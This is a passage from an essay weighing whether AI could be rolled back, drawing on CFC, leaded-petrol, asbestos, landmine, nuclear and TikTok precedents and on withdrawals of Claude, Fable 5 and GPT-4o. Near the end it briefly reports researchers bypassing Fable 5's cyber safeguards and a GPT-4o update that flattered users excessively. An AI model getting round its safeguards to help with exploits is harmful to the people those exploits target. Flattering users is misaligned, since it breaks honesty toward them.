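Some of this money could be recovered, because data centres also run ordinary websites and business software, and other users would value their power connections. But nobody needs that much computing for anything other than AI, so a broad ban would leave much of the equipment nearly worthless. The spending is also several times the combined revenue in the two press reports. The figures are not directly comparable, since the four companies sell many other things, but they suggest that investors have committed to AI well ahead of its users.

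Adoption usually comes first and makes a technology hard to remove, as in Arthur's model. With AI, a handful of companies have built much of the capacity in advance, expecting people to come to depend on it. These companies are rich and easy to organise, and they would resist a ban even if the typical user hardly noticed it. The median user would want $11.40 to give up AI for a month, and so has little reason to campaign for or against a ban.

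### What happens to doctors' skills when AI is switched off

A technology is harder to give up if people have forgotten how to manage without it. The best-known evidence of this with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

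Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a randomised trial, it switched on automatically on some days and was off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system arrived, to allow time for doctors to get used to it.

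Before AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

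If AI caused the drop, patients would be worse off for a while after it was switched off than if their doctors had never had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the system and paid less attention without it. But AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have worked faster, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

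In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) gives the missing times as one of her main criticisms. She also thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustment. Other results in the study support these doubts. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the AI was on, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues take this lower rate as a sign that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

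The study is therefore a reason for concern but not much more. It covers three months of part-time use, and nobody tested whether the doctors' detection rate would recover if AI were permanently withdrawn. Experienced doctors would probably relearn their old habits fairly quickly. The more serious risk is to people who train with AI from the start and never learn to work without it, but the study included no trainees.

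Withdrawing a technology can be easy at an early stage, as it was at Zhou's hospital. Her unit tried a similar device for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, not a significant difference. The unit then stopped using the device. Nobody had dismissed staff or redesigned the clinic around it, so the doctors went back to working as they had before.

### The case that AI is spreading slowly

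Narayanan and Kapoor give a general reason to think AI is less entrenched than its user numbers suggest. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption is slower because people have to change their habits and organisations their procedures. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity and computers did.

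Narayanan and Kapoor's main figure is the share of all working hours that generative AI assisted with. In August 2024 it was only 0.5% to 3.5%, although 40% of American adults used the technology. Headlines compared the 40% favourably with the personal computer, which took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They think AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

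Narayanan and Kapoor also find that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, made by the company Epic, performed well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add further checks.

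The figure for working hours is more than two years old, and the evidence since then is mixed. Revenue and the value that people put on chatbots have grown rapidly, which suggests more intensive use. But the share of firms that see any effect on earnings has stayed flat, which suggests that most organisations have still not made the deeper changes that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Their argument about dangerous uses has probably held up better, because it depends more on liability and regulation than on how capable the models are.

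Narayanan and Kapoor do not favour a ban on the grounds that AI is spreading slowly. They think society can adapt to AI as it spreads, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. But their evidence weakens premise 3. If organisations take decades to rebuild themselves around AI, most have not yet done so, and withdrawing it now would disrupt them much less than withdrawing it in the 2040s.

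### Where entrenchment is deep and where it is shallow

AI is most deeply entrenched in the finances of the companies that build it. A ban on all AI would wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of recent investment and most of the revenue of at least two very large companies. A minority of heavy users, and firms that have built agents into their daily work, would also lose something valuable. Even then, the ban could not fully recall models whose weights have been published.

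AI is much less entrenched among ordinary users, among the nearly four in five American firms that do not report using it, and in hospitals and courts, which have adopted it cautiously. There is too little evidence on lost skills to say whether they have made AI harder to remove. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude show more directly than any survey how hard AI is to withdraw.

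Premise 3 is therefore true of AI as an industry, but only partly true of AI as something society relies on. How much this matters depends on what a ban targets. A ban on one company's model leaves its customers with rivals to choose from, much as Arthur's users could fall back on B. A ban on one use, such as chatbots in schools, would affect little of the investment. Only a ban on the whole class would face every form of entrenchment, and investors and suppliers would resist it most. That may not make the ban any easier, since a few companies with a lot to lose can be more effective in politics than a billion people who would each lose a little.

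## Technologies withdrawn after wide use

Governments have withdrawn several technologies that millions of people used every day. These withdrawals are exceptions to the pattern in Premise 4, that societies rarely roll back entrenched technologies. Governments phased out some of the technologies on a schedule of dates and exemptions, and withdrew others almost overnight. The table compares six cases, with TikTok split in two because India and the United States reached opposite results.

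| Case | Use when the ban came | Time to remove | Replacement | Exemptions and compensation | Later weakened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, worldwide | Refrigeration, foams, aerosols and solvents | CFCs: 9 years in rich countries, 23 in poorer ones | Related chemicals that do less harm to ozone | Essential uses and existing equipment; grants to poorer countries | No, governments tightened it |
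| Leaded petrol, worldwide | Almost all petrol in the 1970s | About 50 years | Unleaded petrol | Small aircraft; help for refineries in poorer countries | No |
| Asbestos, United States | About 55,000 tonnes in 1989, down from 803,000 in 1973 | Unfinished after 37 years | Other materials for most uses | Long deadlines for chlorine plants; no compensation | Yes, a court struck down most of the 1989 rule; a 2024 rule stands |
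| Anti-personnel mines, treaty members | Ordinary equipment in many armies | 4 years for stockpiles, 10 for minefields, with extensions | Only partial: other mines remain legal | A few mines for training; no compensation | Yes, five countries left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 22% of electricity in 2010 | 12 years from the 2011 decision | Renewables, coal and imports | About €2.4 billion for four companies | An earlier phase-out was; the 2011 one slipped by months |
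| TikTok, India | About 200 million users | Days | Instagram Reels, YouTube Shorts and Indian apps | None | No |
| TikTok, United States | About 170 million users | Offline for less than a day | Rival apps were available | The law allowed a sale instead | Yes, the president did not enforce it |

Premise 4 therefore cannot mean that rollback is impossible. Rollback could still be rare, or work only under conditions AI does not meet. The Montreal Protocol is the best case for seeing what those conditions might be, because its text details each part of the phase-out.

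### How the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic chemicals. Manufacturers first sold them in 1928 to cool refrigerators and later used them to make foam, propel aerosols and clean microchips. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the stratospheric ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, which was easy because pump sprays did the same job. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed freezing the other uses, but industry blocked the proposal.

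The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which governments signed in September 1987, limits how much of these substances each country may produce and consume, and lowers the limits in steps. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, and each chemical counts in proportion to the ozone it destroys. If a rich country made 100 tonnes of one CFC in 1986, imported 20 and exported 30, it consumed 90 tonnes that year. Under the current schedule, its limit was 90 tonnes from 1989, 22.5 tonnes from 1994 and zero from 1996.

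The first version of the Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, according to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, a guide from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production in rich countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. If members can't reach consensus, they can speed up the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, provided that majorities of both the developing and the other countries agree. The decision binds all members, including those who voted against it. By contrast, a single government can block an agreement under the convention that governs blinding lasers and autonomous weapons.

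Trade measures gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, and to consider restricting imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers unless it met the same limits as members and supplied data to prove it. By 2009 every country had ratified the protocol.

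Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years, and they also received money. China and India joined only after members agreed at the London meeting to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the fund's grants at $4.5 billion, spread over 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Members acknowledged in the treaty that these countries' ability to comply would depend on the money. A government that cannot meet its limits because the aid has fallen short may report this, and the other members must then consider what to do before they start any proceedings against it.

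Chemical companies in rich countries received nothing from the fund, but they could sell replacements for CFCs. Many of the firms that made CFCs also had the plants and chemists needed to make the replacements, so they could gain from a ban that also applied to their competitors.

The phase-out could hardly have worked without its exemptions, which are less well known than its schedule. Members could agree to allow continued production for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. The limits did not count recycled chemicals or chemicals already inside a manufactured product, so a family could keep its old refrigerator and a repairer could refill it with recovered CFCs. This is grandfathering, which lets what is already in use continue while forbidding new supply. The treaty also let some countries add to their 1986 baseline the output of factories under construction or under contract before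 September 1987, if they finished the factories by the end of 1990.

Grandfathering made the ban easier to accept, but it also delayed the benefit. The UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* says the Montreal Protocol has phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, yet NOAA finds that emissions fell by only about 80% between 1987 and 2022. Old equipment and insulating foam still leak, and factories still use some of the chemicals as raw material, which the treaty allows. NOAA calculates that if all emissions had stopped in 2023, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would return to their 1980 level about ten years sooner than it now expects.

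Some exemptions last for decades. Developing countries must stop producing and importing the first generation of CFC replacements by 2030, but they may use 2.5% of the original amount to service equipment until 2040, according to TEAP, the Montreal Protocol's expert panel on technology and economics. Rich countries stopped making new halons, a group of fire-extinguishing gases, in 1994. Airlines continue to use one of them, halon 1301, and delegates were still discussing it in July 2026, according to IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

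### Leaded petrol and the long tail of a phase-out

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run better. The danger to workers was clear by 1924, when exposure at an American refinery killed five and sent dozens to hospital. By the 1970s almost all petrol in the world contained lead.

The first large cuts in leaded petrol came partly because American manufacturers began fitting cars with catalytic converters in the mid-1970s to reduce smog. Lead ruins the converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol, while older ones could keep using leaded petrol until their owners scrapped them. Japan finished removing lead in the 1980s. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union followed in 2000, with a few temporary exceptions. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) claims that most high-income countries had prohibited it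 by the 1980s, which is too early for the United States and most of Europe.

In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. UNEP and a partnership of governments and companies helped 86 of them phase it out by advising officials, testing children's blood and helping refineries upgrade. Oil dealers and lead producers resisted in some places. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, and the last service stations selling it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

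No treaty required countries to remove lead from petrol, and those that kept it faced no trade penalty. The phase-out still succeeded because most of the benefit went to the country that acted. Removing lead protected a country's own children, while the benefit of cutting CFCs was shared worldwide. Drivers also gave up very little, since they bought unleaded petrol at the same pumps. The case shows that a widely used technology can be withdrawn completely, but it took half a century, which offers limited reassurance to anyone who thinks a technology is urgently dangerous.

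### Asbestos and the American courts

Asbestos resists heat and fire, so builders and manufacturers used it in insulation, roofing, pipes and brakes. Inhaling it causes lung disease and cancer, often decades later. American consumption peaked at about 803,000 tonnes in 1973, according to the US Geological Survey. By 1989, before any general ban, it had fallen by more than 90%, largely because customers were frightened and sick workers were suing the manufacturers.

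In 1989 the EPA issued a rule that would have phased out most remaining uses of asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down most of the rule. The court held that the agency had not shown that the rule was the "least burdensome" way to control the risk, as the law then required, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025). The law firm adds that the ruling limited federal regulation for decades. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

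The EPA tried again in March 2024 with a ban on chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still used in the United States. By then the main users were chlorine plants, which pass brine through asbestos diaphragms. The rule gives these plants at least five years to convert, and up to twelve if a company has to convert several. According to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025), the chlorine producer Olin had told the agency in 2022 that no acceptable replacement was available. This is doubtful as a general claim, because plants elsewhere make chlorine with synthetic membranes. But converting an old plant is expensive, and Olin had already closed a large amount of capacity.

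In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, told the court that it would reconsider the ban, but abandoned the plan within weeks. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* reports that neither the industry groups nor the unions and health organisations seeking a stricter rule had proved that the existing one harmed them enough to give them a right to sue. The ban remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it is lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had overturned a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* suggests that this ruling could disrupt chemical regulation as much as the 1991 asbestos decision did.

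Asbestos fits premise 4 better than CFCs or leaded petrol do, though users were not the main obstacle to banning it. By 1989 relatively few industries still needed asbestos. Entrenchment explains why manufacturers sued over the ban, but they defeated it because the law put a heavy burden of proof on the regulator.

### The landmine treaty and the countries that left it

Anti-personnel mines are cheap weapons that explode when someone steps on them, sometimes decades after a war. More than fifty countries had produced them by the 1990s. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. Members have four years to destroy their stocks, apart from a small number for training, and ten years to clear their minefields, though they can ask for longer.

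The Mine Ban Treaty prohibited antipersonnel mines after armies had come to rely on them, and most of its members have complied. But China, India, Russia and the United States never joined, and the first members withdrew in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each notice took effect after six months. All five countries border Russia, whose forces have laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022.

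Ukraine, which is still a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, which the treaty does not allow. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some dropped from drones. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), and Finland, which destroyed about a million when it joined the treaty, plans to start producing one million in 2028.

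About 3% of the mine ban treaty's members have left, leaving 162. The damage is greater than that percentage suggests, because the countries that left are among those most likely to need mines. A member with no hostile neighbour gives up very little by keeping the ban. The treaty has held well among countries where few commanders would have laid mines anyway, but badly among those whose governments expect an invasion.

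A country that leaves the mine treaty also faces no penalty beyond criticism. Members of the Montreal Protocol that went back to making CFCs would risk losing trade, whereas Poland can leave and even consider selling mines to its allies. Better enforcement might have made these governments hesitate, but probably not for long, since they believe their countries' survival may be at stake.

### Does a rollback need a substitute?

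The early and late bans on weapons suggested that timing matters less than whether there is a substitute, meaning something that does the old technology's job well enough for its users to switch. Many people explain the success of the Montreal Protocol the same way, saying that industry already had replacements for CFCs when governments signed.

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes for CFCs. The number of patents stayed low and flat until 1987, when countries signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, and then climbed. Chemists had known most of these molecules for decades, but companies had stopped working on them around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and regulation seemed unlikely.

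To check whether chemical research was growing in general, Dugoua compared the substitutes with air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but do not affect ozone. Relative to these pollutants, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which used a weighted mix of those pollutants as a closer match, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. Patents and articles increased under both methods, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

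Dugoua found a gradual rise in patents for substitutes, which became statistically significant in 1989. If companies had developed substitutes in secret and waited for the treaty before patenting them, patents should have surged immediately afterwards, because each firm would have feared that a competitor would file first. Patents measure effort better than success, but they are a reasonable guide here because chemical companies usually have to patent a product to protect it.

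A substitute therefore need not be ready when governments adopt a ban. For CFCs, it was enough that engineers knew which molecules to try and that the first cuts were modest. The replacements could also be flawed. The first ones, hydrochlorofluorocarbons, still destroy some ozone, and the next, hydrofluorocarbons, are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments later agreed to phase out the first group and cut the second.

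Germany is a harder case, because it gave up working nuclear power stations before it had enough clean electricity to replace them. In 2010 its 17 reactors produced about 22% of its electricity. A 2002 law had set out a gradual phase-out, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. It reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Parliament closed eight reactors immediately and set closing dates for the rest, the last in 2022. During the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government kept the final three running until 15 April 2023.

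By then renewable sources supplied about half of the country's electricity, far more than the reactors ever had. But Germany would probably have built most of those wind farms and solar panels even if it had kept the reactors running, and it could then have burned less coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants and imports made up most of the lost output in the first years, and that the main harm was deaths from air pollution.

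Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a government can carry out a rollback even when the replacement is worse in an important respect. It does not show that people will give up a service with nothing in its place, because Germans still had electricity. In 2016 the constitutional court ruled that the plants' owners were entitled to some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

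India banned TikTok without waiting for a substitute. On 29 June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with China, the government blocked TikTok, which had about 200 million users in India, and 58 other Chinese apps. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores, internet providers blocked it, and within days it was unavailable in India. Instagram launched its short-video feature, Reels, there the following week, and YouTube began testing Shorts there in September. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021. People who had earned a living on TikTok lost their followers and received no compensation.

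TikTok's viewers lost little because they could soon watch similar videos elsewhere. Rivals appeared quickly, which suggests that a ban can encourage substitutes by opening a large market to competitors. This probably works better for a popular app like TikTok than for a power station, which hospitals and factories depend on.

The American case shows that a substitute is not enough to make a ban hold. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business within about nine months, or app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline the next evening and returned within a day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcing the ban. Once in office he postponed enforcement several times. In January 2026 a new company led by American investors took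 over the business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

The American law on TikTok partly achieved its aim of changing the app's owner, though the change came a year late and left ByteDance with a stake. As a ban, it failed. American users in 2025 had better alternatives than Indian users had in 2020, since Reels and Shorts were both well established, and the two countries had comparable numbers of users. The outcomes differed mainly for political reasons. India's government acted at once, during a national emergency, while the American law gave the company and its users nine months to find allies. A long schedule helped manufacturers adapt to the loss of CFCs, but it also gives opponents time to organise.

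### What the successful withdrawals share

CFCs, leaded petrol, German nuclear reactors and TikTok in India are very different technologies, but each had substitutes, so people still had refrigerators, cars, electricity and short videos after the bans. The mine treaty requires a greater sacrifice, because a small army has few other cheap ways to slow down a large one.

Governments could also enforce each ban through a manageable number of companies. A limited number of chemical plants made CFCs, so governments could end their use without inspecting every kitchen. Refineries controlled what went into petrol, and four companies ran Germany's reactors. India needed the cooperation of two app stores and its internet providers. Mines are easier to make, and armed groups in several countries assemble their own.

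Compensation was less consistent. Poorer countries received grants under the Montreal Protocol and German utilities won money in court, but TikTok's Indian creators received nothing. Payment seems to depend on whether the people or countries that a ban hurts can block it or sue. China and India could have kept making CFCs, so other countries had reason to pay them, but the creators had no similar power to resist India's ban.

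Exemptions appear in almost every case, and they usually protect whoever would find it hardest to change. They often make a ban possible, because trying to end every use at once gives the most dependent users a reason to fight the whole rule. The American chlorine industry used asbestos for longer than almost anyone else and was still fighting the ban in 2026. Exemptions also cause delay, as the CFCs still leaking from old foam show.

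### Nobody knows how often rollback fails

These six well-known cases cannot show how often rollback succeeds, because people study them for what was unusual about them. Four successes would be an impressive record if governments had made only ten serious attempts to withdraw an entrenched technology, but would suggest that premise 4 is right if they had made two hundred. Nobody has a full count of the attempts, and failed ones are especially easy to miss because a proposal dropped in committee leaves few records.

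Some attempts to withdraw a widely used technology have famously failed. The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Drinkers had no legal substitute they wanted, and anyone with sugar and yeast could make alcohol illegally. But completed withdrawals can be forgotten, since younger people never see what their parents gave up.

The number of withdrawn technologies also depends on what counts as a technology. If individual products count, rollback is routine, because companies and regulators often take them off the market. The drug company Merck, for example, withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Patients switched to other painkillers. Removing a whole class, such as all painkillers, is so rare that it is hard to name an example. Premise 4 is therefore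 plausible for classes, false for products and uncertain for cases in between, such as CFCs, which were a family of chemicals but only one way to cool a refrigerator.

### Which cases AI resembles

The most capable AI systems resemble CFCs in that few companies can make them. Training one requires large data centres and specialised chips, which are about as hard to hide as a chemical plant. Governments could in principle apply the Montreal Protocol's approach to the chips, limiting production and refusing to trade with countries outside the agreement. They could also let existing systems run while stopping the supply of new ones, as they did with refrigerators that used CFCs.

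AI resembles these technologies less closely in the evidence of harm. By 1988 scientists had measured the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and traced it to CFCs, and doctors could detect lead in a child's blood. Experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so a government that imposed a costly phase-out would have to defend it in court and at elections on much less settled evidence. Even the regulator in the 1991 asbestos case lost, after spending ten years studying a substance widely known to be deadly.

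Published AI models are more like mines, because people can copy them easily and use them without any company's help. Military AI is also like mines, because a government that expects to fight a rival that has autonomous weapons has the same motive to leave a treaty as Finland had. Of the six cases, mines give the strongest support for premise 4, and that support applies to the uses of AI that armies value most.

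AI investors are in a similar position to the owners of Germany's reactors, but have far more money at stake. Compensating them for even 1% of the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 would cost more than the Montreal fund has granted in its entire history. A phase-out that let companies keep earning money from data centres they had already built would considerably reduce the compensation owed.

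For ordinary users, losing one AI model would be much like losing TikTok in India, where viewers moved to Reels. A ban on all AI would leave them with nothing that does the same job, which none of the successful withdrawals did. The prohibition of alcohol may therefore be a closer precedent for it than the phase-out of CFCs.

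## AI systems withdrawn after deployment

Companies and governments have already withdrawn AI systems that people were using, so there is some evidence on premise 4 from AI itself. In many cases they withdrew one model, and in others they stopped one use of AI, such as sorting visa applications. Attempts to take away access to AI in general are much rarer, and the nearest example is Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023, which lasted four weeks.

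### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department was using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, by early 2025. Claude was the first AI model to run on the department's classified networks, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Staff used it to search large datasets, summarise intelligence and write software. It also worked inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analysts use to organise satellite images and drone footage and pick out possible targets. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes Claude as closer to a chatbot than an agent, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

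The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Reuters dates the designation to 3 March. Anthropic's court petition dates the notice to 4 March, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

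CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports on a memo of 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. It gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Claude from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same period to stop using it on defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical operations that had no viable alternative. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for essential uses followed the same principle.

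Many users did not want to switch. Reuters found staff who were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Some employees went back to Microsoft Excel for searches that Claude had been doing. Programmers complained about losing both Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) and the agents they had built to sift data.

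Replacing Claude was hard mostly because of what people had built and learned around it. Swapping one model for another was simple, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American, and OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. But Maven contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of it. Users who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes had to learn those of a new model. Replacement systems also needed security certification, which Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters could take 12 to 18 months.

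Courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the blacklisting was lawful, because Hegseth had acted under two statutes and Anthropic challenged each action in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the president's government-wide ban. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that she found officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no proper notice or hearing. She also found that Anthropic had no access to its models once the military had installed them, which weakened the argument that it might sabotage them.

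On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude, but civilian agencies no longer had to. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to rehear it.

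The lawsuits had little effect on the removal. Lin suspended the ban in March, but a government lawyer said in late July that the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Claude and meant to finish by 30 September. The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* reports that her August ruling also left the department free to move to other suppliers.

On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and gave the same statement to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The BBC's sources said that staff were still using Claude a week earlier, including for operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. On 20 November CNBC asked Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, whether it was using Claude at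 all. He replied "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer was narrower than the October statement, so some minor use may remain.

The removal took just over seven months from the president's order, about a month longer than the memo allowed, and the department carried it out during a war. Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are not "plug and play" once an organisation has integrated them. She is right, but seven months is short compared with the nine years rich countries took to phase out CFCs. Removal was quicker at the Department of Health and Human Services, where Claude was newer, having been given to all staff only in December. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that an official there announced almost immediately that the department was disabling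 it.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is good evidence that a large organisation can give up a model it depends on when other models can do the work, but it is not evidence that anyone could give up all of them. The Pentagon had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and some military departments adopted OpenAI's tools more widely while the Pentagon was phasing out Claude. It removed Claude because it wanted fewer limits on military AI.

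### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can also make a model unavailable to everyone at once. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive for public release.

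On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government that barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national access* (2026) notes that the order did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

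The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that a general rule of this kind would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both claims.

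Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. According to DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after the company made commitments on security.

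The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days and ended after the developer fixed the fault behind it, much as the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments ended once scientists had agreed on safety rules. The case provides little evidence about entrenchment, because users had had the model for only three days. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but three days is too short a time for an office to reorganise itself around a model, and customers could go back to what they had used the week before.

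The case is better evidence about enforcement. Fable 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic and a few cloud companies controlled, so the government didn't need inspectors or cooperation from users. It sent a letter to one company, and the model went offline that evening.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

Companies also withdraw models for their own reasons. Developers regularly retire old models because each takes up computing capacity, and most customers move to the next version without complaint. Sometimes a developer reverses a release within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter people excessively. GPT-4o later became the best-known case of users resisting a model's retirement.

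OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users found the new model colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. He later said the company would give plenty of notice before retiring it.

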